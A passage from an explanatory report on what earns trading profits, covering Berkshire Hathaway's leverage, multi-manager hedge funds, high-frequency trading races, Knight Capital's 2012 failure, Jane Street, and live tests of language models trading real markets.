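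Much of Berkshire's leverage came from insurance. Customers pay premiums before they make claims, and the insurer can invest the money, known as *float*, in the meantime. Float made up about a third of Berkshire's liabilities and cost it roughly 3 percentage points less than the government paid on Treasury bills. With about 70 cents of net borrowing for each dollar of capital, that discount added somewhat less than 1 percentage point a year to its return. The low cost of float therefore explains little of Berkshire's record. Its reliability probably mattered more, because policyholders do not make margin calls when share prices fall.

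To explain the returns on the shares Berkshire bought, the study compares Berkshire with simple trading rules. One rule is to buy safe shares, which move less than the market, and short riskier ones. Safe shares have historically earned more than their risk would suggest, perhaps because investors who cannot borrow buy risky shares to raise their returns. Another rule is to buy shares in profitable, stable and growing companies and short those in poor-quality ones. Berkshire's alpha against the market alone was about 13% a year. After allowing for these rules and some older ones, such as buying cheap shares, it fell to about 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The alpha on Berkshire's portfolio of listed shares fell almost to zero.

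A computer could have earned much of Buffett's return by using 1.7x leverage to buy cheap, safe, good-quality shares. All three economists who found this worked at AQR, which sells funds that follow such rules, so they had a commercial interest in the result. The result also relies on hindsight. Economists documented the quality rule decades after Buffett began using something like it, and nobody in 1976 could have bought an index fund based on it. I think the gain from choosing those shares before others understood why they did well was a return to analysis, even if an analyst today would get less credit for the same choice.

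Buffett also chose the funding. He bought his first insurers in 1967, long before most investors saw float as a source of leverage. He needed that funding between mid-1998 and early 2000, when Berkshire's shares fell 44% while the market rose 32%. A hedge fund with that record would probably have lost most of its clients, but Buffett did not have to sell anything.

### Hundreds of small teams

Citadel, Millennium and Point72 use their capital in another way. These *multi-manager funds* divide it among many small teams, each with its own market and its own limit on losses, and usually require the teams to hedge away the market's overall movement. Size then helps by adding independent bets. If each team has an information ratio of 0.5, the whole fund's ratio depends on how many teams there are and how closely their results are correlated:

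| Teams | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 8.7 | 1.6 |

Even a small correlation between the teams' results removes most of the benefit of going from 10 teams to 300. But an information ratio of 1.5 is still very valuable, because lenders will finance steady results. If a fund used leverage to raise its alpha to 8%, its yearly result would vary by about 5 percentage points with a ratio of 1.5, and by 16 with a ratio of 0.5.

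These firms cut losing teams quickly. A common rule halves a team's capital after a loss of about 5% and closes the team soon after that. If a team's annual returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the chance of ever falling 5% below its starting value is about 14% with an information ratio of 1, and 37% with a ratio of 0.5. A team with no edge will eventually fall that far. The rule therefore removes many unlucky teams along with the bad ones, and only a firm with many teams can tolerate losing them. It can also set off forced selling like that of August 2007. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* attributes part of the losses in October 2026 to crowded technology positions.

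Many multi-manager funds pass their costs on to investors, including salaries, data and traders' bonuses. Suppose one team makes $100 million and another loses $80 million. If the first team gets 20% of its profit, its bonus equals the fund's entire $20 million net gain. BNP Paribas estimated that investors in funds with such fees kept 41 cents of each dollar earned in 2023. At that rate, a fund has to make about 24% to give its investors 10%.

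After fees, Citadel's Wellington fund and Millennium each returned a little over 10% in 2025, roughly 6 points more than Treasury bills, with little market risk. The S&P 500 returned about 18%, but comparing the funds with it is somewhat unfair because they hedge most of their exposure to the market. In 2026, Wellington was up 15.3% by the end of October, according to *Citadel Plans to Return About $3.5 Billion in 2026 Profits to Investors* (2026). Without July, when it bought Situational Awareness's shares, the gain would have been about 9%. Wellington made 1.7% in October, when the average hedge fund lost 1.2% (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds lose 1.2% in October as macro strategies slump, Citco finds*). Citadel, Millennium and Point72 all made money during November's selloff, according to Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*.

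These are some of the most successful firms of their type, so their results are weak evidence of what an average multi-manager fund earns. They also seem to have more money than they can use. Citadel gave back about $33 billion to investors between 2017 and 2025 and plans to return about half of its 2026 profits, presumably because market impact would reduce the return on the extra money.

### Which advantages of size are real?

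Most of the extra return that rich households and large endowments earn appears to be compensation for risk. Someone with $10,000 could earn much of it by holding more shares and fewer deposits, if they could bear the losses.

The remaining advantages of having more capital are cheaper borrowing, funding that lenders and investors cannot suddenly withdraw, enough independent teams to make results steady, and access to some private companies. The first three mostly make an existing edge more profitable. A multi-manager fund whose teams had no edge would have steadier losses, and float invested in bad shares would have hurt Berkshire. Access to private companies is closer to a return to capital alone, but the endowment results suggest it is unreliable.

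Staying power does not always require wealth. A saver with a steady job, no debt and $10,000 in an index fund has no lender who can make a margin call and no clients who can withdraw money. In July 2026, that saver was less likely to be forced to sell than a fund with tens of billions of dollars.

Even so, a small real advantage is worth a lot to an investor who can keep it. At 6.6% a year, money grows about 13-fold in 40 years. At 7.6% it grows about 19-fold, a difference of nearly $6 billion on a starting fortune of $1 billion.

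## What do high-frequency traders earn their money from?

High-frequency trading firms use computers that react in milliseconds or less, and they hold most positions only briefly. Size adds a percentage point or two a year for the large investors discussed so far, while a high-frequency firm's yearly trading revenue, before costs, can exceed its capital. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, collected the public filings of five such firms for 2009–2015 and found that this revenue ranged from 60% to 237% of capital.

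High-frequency traders profit from speed mainly by making markets and by trading against other people's out-of-date prices.

### Earning the spread

An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of all the current offers to buy and sell a share. A very short one might look like this:

| | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | $50.03 | 900 |
| | $50.01 | 500 |
| Offers to buy | $49.99 | 400 |
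| | $49.97 | 1,000 |

Suppose anyone who wants to buy a share immediately pays $50.01, and anyone who wants to sell one immediately gets $49.99. The 2-cent gap is the *bid–ask spread*. A market maker posts offers both to buy and to sell. If one customer sells to it at $49.99 and another buys from it at $50.01, it earns 2 cents a share without needing an opinion about the company.

A market maker risks trading with customers who know something it doesn't. Suppose it makes 100 trades of one share each. In 80 of them the customer has no special information, and the market maker earns half the spread, or 1 cent, on each. The other 20 come just before the price moves 4 cents against it, so it loses 3 cents on each after counting the half-spread. Its total profit is 80 − 60 = 20 cents.

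If the market maker can cancel its offers in time to avoid half of the bad trades, its profit rises to 50 cents. A faster computer or a better forecast of which trades will be bad might make that possible. *Analysis* can therefore earn money in market making, but its effect may be hard for outsiders to see in quoted prices. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026) examines markets with two, three and four market makers and gives one of them better information. That firm avoids more of the bad trades, and profits shift between the firms, but its rivals do not widen their spreads on average.

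### A race from Chicago to New Jersey

A *stale quote* is an offer that its owner has not yet updated after news. Futures on the S&P 500 trade in Chicago, while a fund that holds the same stocks trades in data centers in New Jersey, about 1,200 kilometers away. Suppose a market maker in New Jersey is offering 1,000 shares of the fund at $600.01 each. A large order in Chicago then pushes up the futures price enough to make each share of the fund worth $600.05.

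| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | The futures price jumps in Chicago. |
| About 4 milliseconds | The new price reaches New Jersey by microwave radio. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and two rival firms send orders to buy at $600.01. |
| A few microseconds later | The exchange receives the three messages and handles them one at a time. One rival's order comes first and buys all 1,000 shares. |
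| Immediately afterwards | The exchange rejects the second rival's order and tells the market maker that it is too late to cancel. |
| About 6.5 milliseconds | The new price arrives by fiber-optic cable, and traders who rely on the cable find nothing left to buy. |

The winner has gained $40 and the market maker has lost $40. All three firms had the same information and drew the same conclusion, so analysis did not decide the result. More money would not have helped either, because only 1,000 shares were for sale.

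If the three firms are equally fast, the market maker cancels in time in one race out of three, and with nine equally fast rivals it would do so in only one out of ten. It has to widen its spread to cover its losses in the other races, so other investors pay for them.

### Faster races for the same prize

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured price gaps between the futures and the fund. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from a gap hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. How often gaps appeared depended mainly on how much the market moved.

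Traders spent heavily on speed in those years. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area. It cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but it was soon too slow to compete with microwave links. These investments changed which traders earned the profits but did not increase the total profit available.

Budish and his co-authors blame the race for speed on the rule that exchanges handle orders one at a time. They propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trading them all at a single price. Being a microsecond faster would then gain a firm almost nothing, and firms would have to compete on price. Exchanges have a reason to resist, since they sell fast connections and data to the racing firms. *Will the Market Fix the Market?* finds that competition keeps American exchanges' trading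 fees low, but that they still take part of the profits from the race by selling speed.

The prize in that one pair of markets was only about $75 million a year. Estimating the total requires data on the losers of each race as well as the winners, but public data leave out failed orders. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used the complete record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

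| Races in the 100 largest British companies | |
|---|---|
| Races per company per day | 537 |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume | 22% |
| Average profit per race | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

Profit is uncertain even in a race. About 20% of races showed a loss one second afterwards. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange.

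The 537 races a day in each company's shares are worth about £2 each, or about £1,100 in total. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth £60 million a year for all British shares and about $5 billion for shares worldwide. Other reasonable definitions of a race give worldwide figures between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. The worldwide estimate extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange and leaves out futures, currencies, bonds and options. The races add roughly 50 pence to the cost of a £10,000 trade, which few investors would notice, but eliminating them would cut what investors pay to trade immediately by about 17%.

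The six leading firms took about 80% of the offers traded in races but had posted only 42% of them. Most of the profit from races therefore came from slower traders.

### Newer evidence on speed

Recent data from other markets mostly support this account. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds that orders for Chicago futures also reach the exchange within microseconds of each other. Races between traders are the leading explanation, but the public data do not include the failed orders that would prove it.

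Speed is most valuable where the rules fix a price that has gone out of date. Many *dark pools*, which are private trading venues that don't display orders, copy their prices from the public exchanges. When those prices are stale, high-frequency traders profit more often than any analyst is right about the value of a company. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research which found that they were on the profitable side of 96 to 99% of dark pool trades at stale prices.

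Cryptocurrency markets are a partial exception to the finding that the profit on each trade stays the same as traders get faster. Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *A Truckload of Satoshis*, looked for traders on the exchange Binance who converted one major currency into another through a third because this was slightly cheaper than converting directly. The data are anonymous, so they had to guess which trades belonged together. They found about 402 million such conversions in just under six years, with a total profit of $31.2 million, or about 8 cents each. The conversions became faster, as in Chicago, but the profit on each also fell. Perhaps the large early price gaps came from a young market with few competitors, whereas gaps between Chicago and New Jersey appear whenever news reaches one market first.

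The two uses of speed also affect other investors very differently. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, trained a model on 2009 data that identified fast traders, and used it to estimate their activity in 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to 2023. They compared typical differences (one standard deviation) in each kind of activity:

| | More fast market making | More fast taking of other people's offers |
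|---|---|---|
| Bid–ask spread | 28% lower | 38% higher |
| Information in the price before an earnings report | 9% more | 18% less |

Ibikunle and colleagues warn against reading these results as precise causal effects, because fast traders choose where to trade. The model's data also included no identified American trades after 2009, though a similar model for Paris worked as well in 2017 as in 2010. If the pattern is causal, liquidity-taking by fast traders lowers the return on slower kinds of analysis, because an investor who spends weeks studying a company and then buys its shares gradually pays a wider spread on each purchase.

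### Being faster than the others

Baron and his co-authors tested whether speed explains which firms make the most money. Swedish regulators gave them records of every trade in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014, including the traders' names. Each month, they ranked 16 high-frequency firms by how quickly each could react after someone accepted one of its offers.

A firm outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor (roughly $1,400) a day in these stocks. The fastest earned about 51,000 kronor, nearly five times as much. After adjusting for a firm's speed rank, its actual reaction time explained little of its earnings. The fastest reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to 10 over the five years, so a leading firm that didn't get faster would have lost its lead.

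The fastest firms made more money because they made more trades. They did not earn reliably more per krona traded, which suggests that they were no better than slower rivals at predicting prices. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, firms that rose in the speed ranking increased their revenue more than firms that fell. This is evidence that speed increases revenue, but it comes from only seven cases.

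Success also persisted much more strongly among high-frequency traders than it does among mutual funds. Revenue stayed concentrated in a few firms, and new firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. The fastest trader keeps its advantage until another becomes faster, whereas a mutual fund loses its advantage if investors give it too much money.

Money alone does not seem to make a firm the fastest. In the filings Baron and colleagues examined, fixed costs such as equipment, data and communications were only 15 to 30% of total costs, and profits were 27 to 65% of trading revenue. If anyone could match the leaders by buying the same equipment, margins that high should have attracted successful rivals. Building a system that is consistently a few microseconds faster takes rare engineering skill. About half of the firms in the Swedish data reacted far more slowly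 than the leaders, and may have used their computers to analyze more information instead of competing on speed.

### Why they so rarely lose money

When Virtu, one of the largest high-frequency firms, first prepared to go public, it reported that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. Yet its chief executive has said that only about 51 to 52% of its trades make money.

Both can be true because Virtu makes so many trades. Under Grinold's rule, results become more reliable with the square root of the number of independent bets. A firm that wins 51% of its even-money bets could expect this many losing days:

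| Bets per day | Chance of a losing day | Losing days in a 250-day year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 66 |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 6 |
| 25,000 | 0.08% | One every five years |

A firm would therefore need about 25,000 independent bets a day to match Virtu's record. Virtu's trades are neither independent nor even-money, so it probably needs more of them. High-frequency firms also usually end the day holding almost nothing, which protects them from overnight news.

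Most fast traders lose money much more often. The median firm in the Swedish data had a Sharpe ratio of 1.61, which implies losses on about 46% of days. A firm at the 90th percentile had a ratio of 11.1, which implies losses on about 24% of days. But these figures cover only 25 stocks. A firm that trades thousands of securities around the world can diversify much more, and so lose money on fewer days.

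High-frequency firms need little capital because they use the same money again and again. The median firm in the Swedish data earned about 57 kronor per million kronor traded. At that margin, a firm with $10 million of capital that trades $500 million a day would earn about $28,500 a day before costs. That is about $7.1 million a year, or 71% of its capital.

But a second $10 million would not bring in another $7 million. The winner of the race described earlier could make only $40, because that was all the stale quote was worth. If a firm already wins most of the races it enters, it has no use for extra money. Each trade uses little capital for a very short time, which makes the firm's percentage return very high but also limits its dollar profit.

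### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Making many small bets protects a firm only if the bets don't all go wrong together. In 2012 Knight Capital was one of the largest market makers in American shares. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes how it failed.

Knight had written new software for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight computers that needed it. The new software used a signal that had once switched on a function Knight had stopped using years before but never deleted. When trading opened, the signal switched the old function back on in the eighth computer. That function sent out orders without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough.

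While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of $3.15 billion in other stocks. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new software from the seven computers where it was working correctly, and those began to malfunction as well.

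Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, about four times its profit for all of 2011. A firm earning $57 per $1 million traded would have to trade about $8 trillion to earn that much. Goldman Sachs bought the unwanted positions at a discount, and a group of investors put in $400 million to keep Knight in business in return for most of the company. One of those investors, the high-frequency trading firm Getco, merged with Knight the following year.

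Knight's automated trading turned one error into millions of trades before anyone could stop it, and the firm then needed other people's capital to survive. None of this involved a mistaken view about any company. Bad software can do as much damage in minutes as leverage can do to a fund in hours or days.

### Beyond speed

The largest trading firms now operate on a far larger scale than races worth £2. Jane Street took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, about 11% more than JPMorgan, its nearest rival, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). It had 3,500 employees, so revenue averaged about $11 million per employee. It took in $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

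Some of this revenue comes from holding investments rather than trading quickly. Jane Street owns stakes in private companies and counts increases in their estimated value as trading revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that these stakes added about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025, about 12% of trading revenue. Most of that came from Anthropic, an AI company. Jane Street had bought Anthropic shares in 2024 from the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. By June 2026 its stakes in private companies were worth $20 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Secretive Wall Street powerhouse Jane Street seizes the AI spotlight* (2026).

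Jane Street's trading revenue from January 2025 to March 2026 was $55.7 billion. Even if its entire $20 billion private portfolio was profit made in those 15 months, along with the $7.5 billion that its stake in Situational Awareness had gained at its peak, about $28 billion would have come from elsewhere. Both assumptions are far too generous, but the remainder could be smaller if Jane Street had also made large profits on private stakes it had already sold.

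Races for stale share prices cannot explain the $28 billion either. Aquilina and his co-authors' central estimate implies that winning every such race in the world would have brought in about $6 billion over 15 months. Even their highest estimate for 2020, an unusually busy year, implies $14 billion over the same length of time. Races in futures, options and bonds would add to these figures, and trading has grown since then, but Jane Street doesn't win every race.

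Much of the rest probably comes from market making on a larger scale. Jane Street specializes in exchange-traded funds, which hold other assets, such as hundreds of bonds, and whose shares trade all day. If a pension fund wants to sell $50 million of a bond fund at once, Jane Street might buy the shares for 0.1% less than it thinks the bonds are worth, hedge against changes in interest rates, and spend several days exchanging the shares for bonds and selling the bonds. If nothing goes wrong, it makes $50,000 before costs, about as much as it would make by winning 16,000 London races.

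A trade like this needs analysis and capital, and being a few microseconds faster hardly matters. Some of the bonds may not have traded for days, so Jane Street has to estimate their prices. It also needs $50 million for several days and has to be able to bear losses while it waits.

In July 2025 India's market regulator accused Jane Street of pushing a share index up and down to profit from much larger positions in options, and ordered it to hand over about $570 million. Jane Street denied manipulating the market and said it had been keeping related prices in line. If the regulator is right, some of the firm's profit came from having enough capital to move the market rather than from good pricing.

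Citadel Securities, which is separate from the hedge fund Citadel though Ken Griffin founded both, also gains an advantage by paying retail brokers to send it their customers' orders. These customers seldom know anything that is about to move the price, so they are much safer to trade with than a hedge fund. In the example of 100 trades, a market maker whose customers included five informed traders instead of 20 would earn 80 cents instead of 20 cents. A firm needs speed and good forecasts to offer these customers attractive prices, and it must be large enough to handle millions of orders for a broker every day. Citadel Securities had $9.7 billion of trading revenue in 2024 and a record second quarter in 2026.

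### Analysis, speed or capital?

Speed decides who wins a race between high-frequency traders. Analysis matters there mainly through the engineering that makes a firm fast, and capital matters little because the sums are small. In ordinary market making, speed and analysis can partly replace each other, because both help a firm avoid trading with people who know more. Neither Jane Street nor Citadel Securities publishes how much it earns from each, so outsiders cannot divide up their revenue precisely.

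Capital has become more important as these firms have grown. Jane Street trades only its own money, so it has to build up most of its capital by keeping profits and borrowing. Citadel Securities sold a $1.15 billion stake to two venture capital firms in 2022. With more capital, a firm can make larger trades, hold them for longer, and invest in private companies. In April 2026 Jane Street put $1 billion into CoreWeave and agreed to spend $6 billion on CoreWeave's computers, which is more money than a firm that held every position for a few seconds could use.

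But analysis and speed came first. Jane Street started 26 years ago with a handful of people, and it could not have financed $50 million trades in bond funds without first making money on smaller ones. Its capital is largely profit from earlier trades, and that capital now lets the firm use the same analysis on a larger scale.

With this growth, Jane Street has lost some of the protection that comes from making thousands of small, brief bets. Virtu could expect other trades to offset a bad one within hours. But when AI shares fell in July 2026, Jane Street had large positions that all depended on the same industry, and it lost about $15 billion in a month.

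## How have AI systems done at trading?

Trading firms have relied for years on software built for trading. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether general-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can make money by choosing trades themselves. Most of the models lost money, but the tests were short and the models are now old.

### Why tests on past data mislead

The usual way to test a trading strategy is a *backtest*, which calculates what the strategy would have earned at past prices. Backtests are unreliable for language models because a model's training data may include what happened next. A model trained in 2025 has been trained on many articles about the stock market crash of March 2020, so its simulated trades for that month are weak evidence of trading skill. Economists call this *look-ahead bias*.

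Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual American shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the movements correlated at 0.69 with the real ranking. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

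A model's memory of past outcomes can account for much of its profit in a backtest. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) adjusted five small models so that this memory had less influence on their answers, which cut one model's average backtest return by 67%. In 2025, a year outside the training data of the three larger models, the adjustment changed their average Sharpe ratio by no more than 0.1, which suggests that it reduced the influence of memory without reducing their skill.

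*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a test for the problem. It treats a model's forecast as the sum of two parts:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{what the evidence implies} + \text{an error of size } \gamma L$$

*L* measures how well the model has memorized a particular company and period, and γ measures how strongly that memorization affects its forecasts. Accuracy alone cannot separate the two parts. The test therefore checks whether the forecasts are more accurate for the companies and periods the model has memorized best, which would mean that some of its apparent skill is memorization.

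The test's own data can also give a strategy information from the future. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline published at 4:05 p.m. appears next to that day's 4 p.m. closing price. The strategy can then trade on the headline at a price set before it was published. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and shorts it after bad news. The rule made 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when each headline was hidden until its publication and each trade was made at the next opening price.

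Such errors probably explain many of the impressive results researchers have reported. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), the FINSABER project found that correcting for look-ahead and survivorship bias removes much of the alpha in language-model backtests.

Live tests avoid the problem because a model can't have been trained on news that hasn't happened yet. But each trading day happens only once. Wang points out that nobody can rerun the 50-day test in LiveTradeBench, a live contest for language models, to see how a newer model would have done. The same is true of Agent Market Arena, a similar contest.

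### Alpha Arena

The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), all six received the same instructions and market data but no news. They could use up to 20x leverage, and no human could step in.

The contest ended after 17 days. Reports of the final balances differ, perhaps because they come from slightly different times. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the figures shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. The last column uses the figures from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, which match Sina's.

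| Model | Balance shared by the founder | Balance in later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $4,126 | $3,733 |

By either count, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money. But the results depended heavily on when the contest ended. A week earlier, on October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, according to Protos.

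Seventeen days is far too short to identify skill. A model would need an information ratio of about 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in that time, by the formula used earlier for fund managers, compared with 0.5 for a good fund manager. Luck can also easily produce a range of results like the one in the table. A model holding coins with a volatility of 60% a year at an average leverage of 5x would typically gain or lose about 65% of its capital over 17 days.

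Nof1 ran a second round in November and December 2025, in which eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares. Each model had four $10,000 accounts. One had no extra rules, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the model how its rivals were doing, and one allowed more leverage. ThinkAdvisor reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the models together lost about a third of the money.

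Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the account where it could see its rivals' results. Its return across all four accounts was 12.1%, according to Sina, so the other three must have averaged less than 5%. If the model had a real edge in these shares, its results would probably have been more even.

### Longer and larger tests

HKU Business School in Hong Kong had ten AI models trade currencies, precious metals and a stock index for six weeks, starting in April 2026. Each model had $100,000 and traded at live prices with the same tools and leverage settings. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports returns from 9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 and a model from the Chinese company Zhipu roughly broke even.

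Alibaba's Qwen models won both this test and the first Alpha Arena contest. This is weak evidence of skill, because Alibaba would have had a one-in-ten chance of winning again even if all ten models were equally good. DeepSeek fell from second place in Alpha Arena to last in this test. HKU Business School also found that models that did well on reasoning and coding tests did not necessarily trade well.

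Much larger samples come from DX Research Group, a company that builds trading agents, programs in which a language model chooses the trades. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes two of its systems. In the first, users put real money into 3,505 accounts, and an agent traded each account for 21 days in a market of 12 joke cryptocurrencies. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its money.

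The second system traded cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. Only 15% of the agents were ahead for the week, compared with 53% of the humans. The human sample comes from a leaderboard, which may overrepresent successful traders, but the simulation did not deduct the cost of market impact, so the agents' real results would have been worse.

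AI agents have had similar results trading options. *LiveOption* (2026) tested agents on several kinds of option trade, including bets on company earnings, and found that the typical return was negative for every kind.

### Fees, leverage and prompts

Many of the models traded too often. In Alpha Arena's first contest, Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen only 43. Nof1 said that in early runs the models took "quick, tiny gains that fees erased". Fees were especially damaging in the joke-coin market, where every purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so buying and selling 15 times would lose half the money even if prices never moved.

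Fees explain only part of the losses. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees and lost $5,671, according to Protos. Barton and his co-authors calculate that the agents in their second system would have lost $148,000 without fees, compared with $217,000 with them. A trader with no edge loses the trading costs on each trade, so trading less would have reduced these losses but not produced a profit.

The agents also chose their leverage badly. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by how much the market had been moving. The market had moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest, but median leverage was 5x in all six. The Kelly formula implies that, for the same expected return, leverage should have been about 32 times lower in the most volatile group than in the calmest. The exchange forcibly closed 205 of the positions that had run out of collateral. These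 were 3.2% of all positions but accounted for 74% of the gross losses.

Small changes in the information given to a model can change how it trades. Sina reports that slightly rewording Nof1's instructions caused large shifts in how often models traded, how much they bet and whether they bet on rises or falls. DX Research Group's software showed its agents the three coins that had risen most. The agents were 1.75 times as likely to buy the third-ranked coin as the fourth, which the software did not show, although the two were otherwise similar.

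Telling a model to be careful did not help much. Before 45% of their trades, the agents stated how far the price could move before the exchange would close the position. They bet as much on those trades as on the rest, and the exchange closed 5.8% of them, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

Automatic exit rules worked better. When Barton and his co-authors recalculated the results with each position closing after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average result improved by 0.39% of the position, mostly because fewer positions were forced to close. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the trades profitable, which suggests that the agents chose poor trades as well as managing them poorly. DX Research Group sells the software around the model, so it has a reason to emphasize that software, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own agents' losses.

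### Prediction markets

Language models might do better in markets that depend on general knowledge. In a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if a certain film wins an award and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. If a model estimates the chance at 70%, the expected profit from buying the contract is 10 cents by that estimate. But if the price already reflects everything the model has read, the actual expected profit is zero before costs.

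In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. From February 9, the models also traded with real money on a rival exchange, Polymarket.

| Model | Return on Kalshi | Trades on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket | Trades on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
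| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.0% | 0 |

The models could not borrow, and none could put more than 15% of its account into one market, so leverage does not explain the losses on Kalshi. Overtrading explains them only partly, since Grok 4.1 Fast traded the least and lost the most. In the first 34 days, only 15% of the contracts it held until the outcome was known made money, compared with 52% for Grok 4.20. Trading costs were also high. Zhang and his co-authors note that the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. Buying a contract at 50 cents when it can be sold for only 48 means a 4% loss.

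The losses on Polymarket were much smaller, perhaps because the models could choose among all of the exchange's markets instead of a fixed list. But the models also made far fewer trades there, over a period about half as long, so they may have lost less just because they bet less.

AI forecasting has improved since then. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, well within the range of chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports a similar result from another benchmark.

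Today's models would therefore probably lose less money on Kalshi than those Zhang et al. tested. But matching good human forecasters isn't enough to make a profit, because they also trade in these markets and prices already reflect their opinions.

### What is known about the newest models

Nobody appears to have published live trading results for the leading models of autumn 2026, whether in shares, currencies or prediction markets. Nof1 plans another season of Alpha Arena in which models can search the web and reason for longer, but it had not started by late November, according to Sina.

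The closest substitute is to replay recent events that the models have not read about. Wang replayed most of 2026 for six small and medium-sized models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, although three of the six had training data that ran into that year. Wang also replayed 2020 and 2022, which all six models may remember. The models traded 56 large American stocks and saw each headline only after it was published. In some runs, Wang hid company names and dates to make remembering harder.

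None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. The models' trades were no better than random picks from the same industries. The models tended to buy shares with good news, but the two that Wang also tested without headlines earned about as much without them. The models reacted badly to the crash of 2020. On average, they cut their shares from 69% of their money at the market's peak to 14% at the bottom, and by the end of June they had bought back only part of what they had sold.

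A single run could easily miss real skill, because the uncertainty in its yearly alpha was about 7 percentage points. Even a true alpha of 5% would usually have looked like luck. The average over all runs is better evidence, and it rules out a large alpha for this group of models. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models, which Wang did not test. Two runs of the same model on the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a contest that runs each model only once cannot rank the models reliably.

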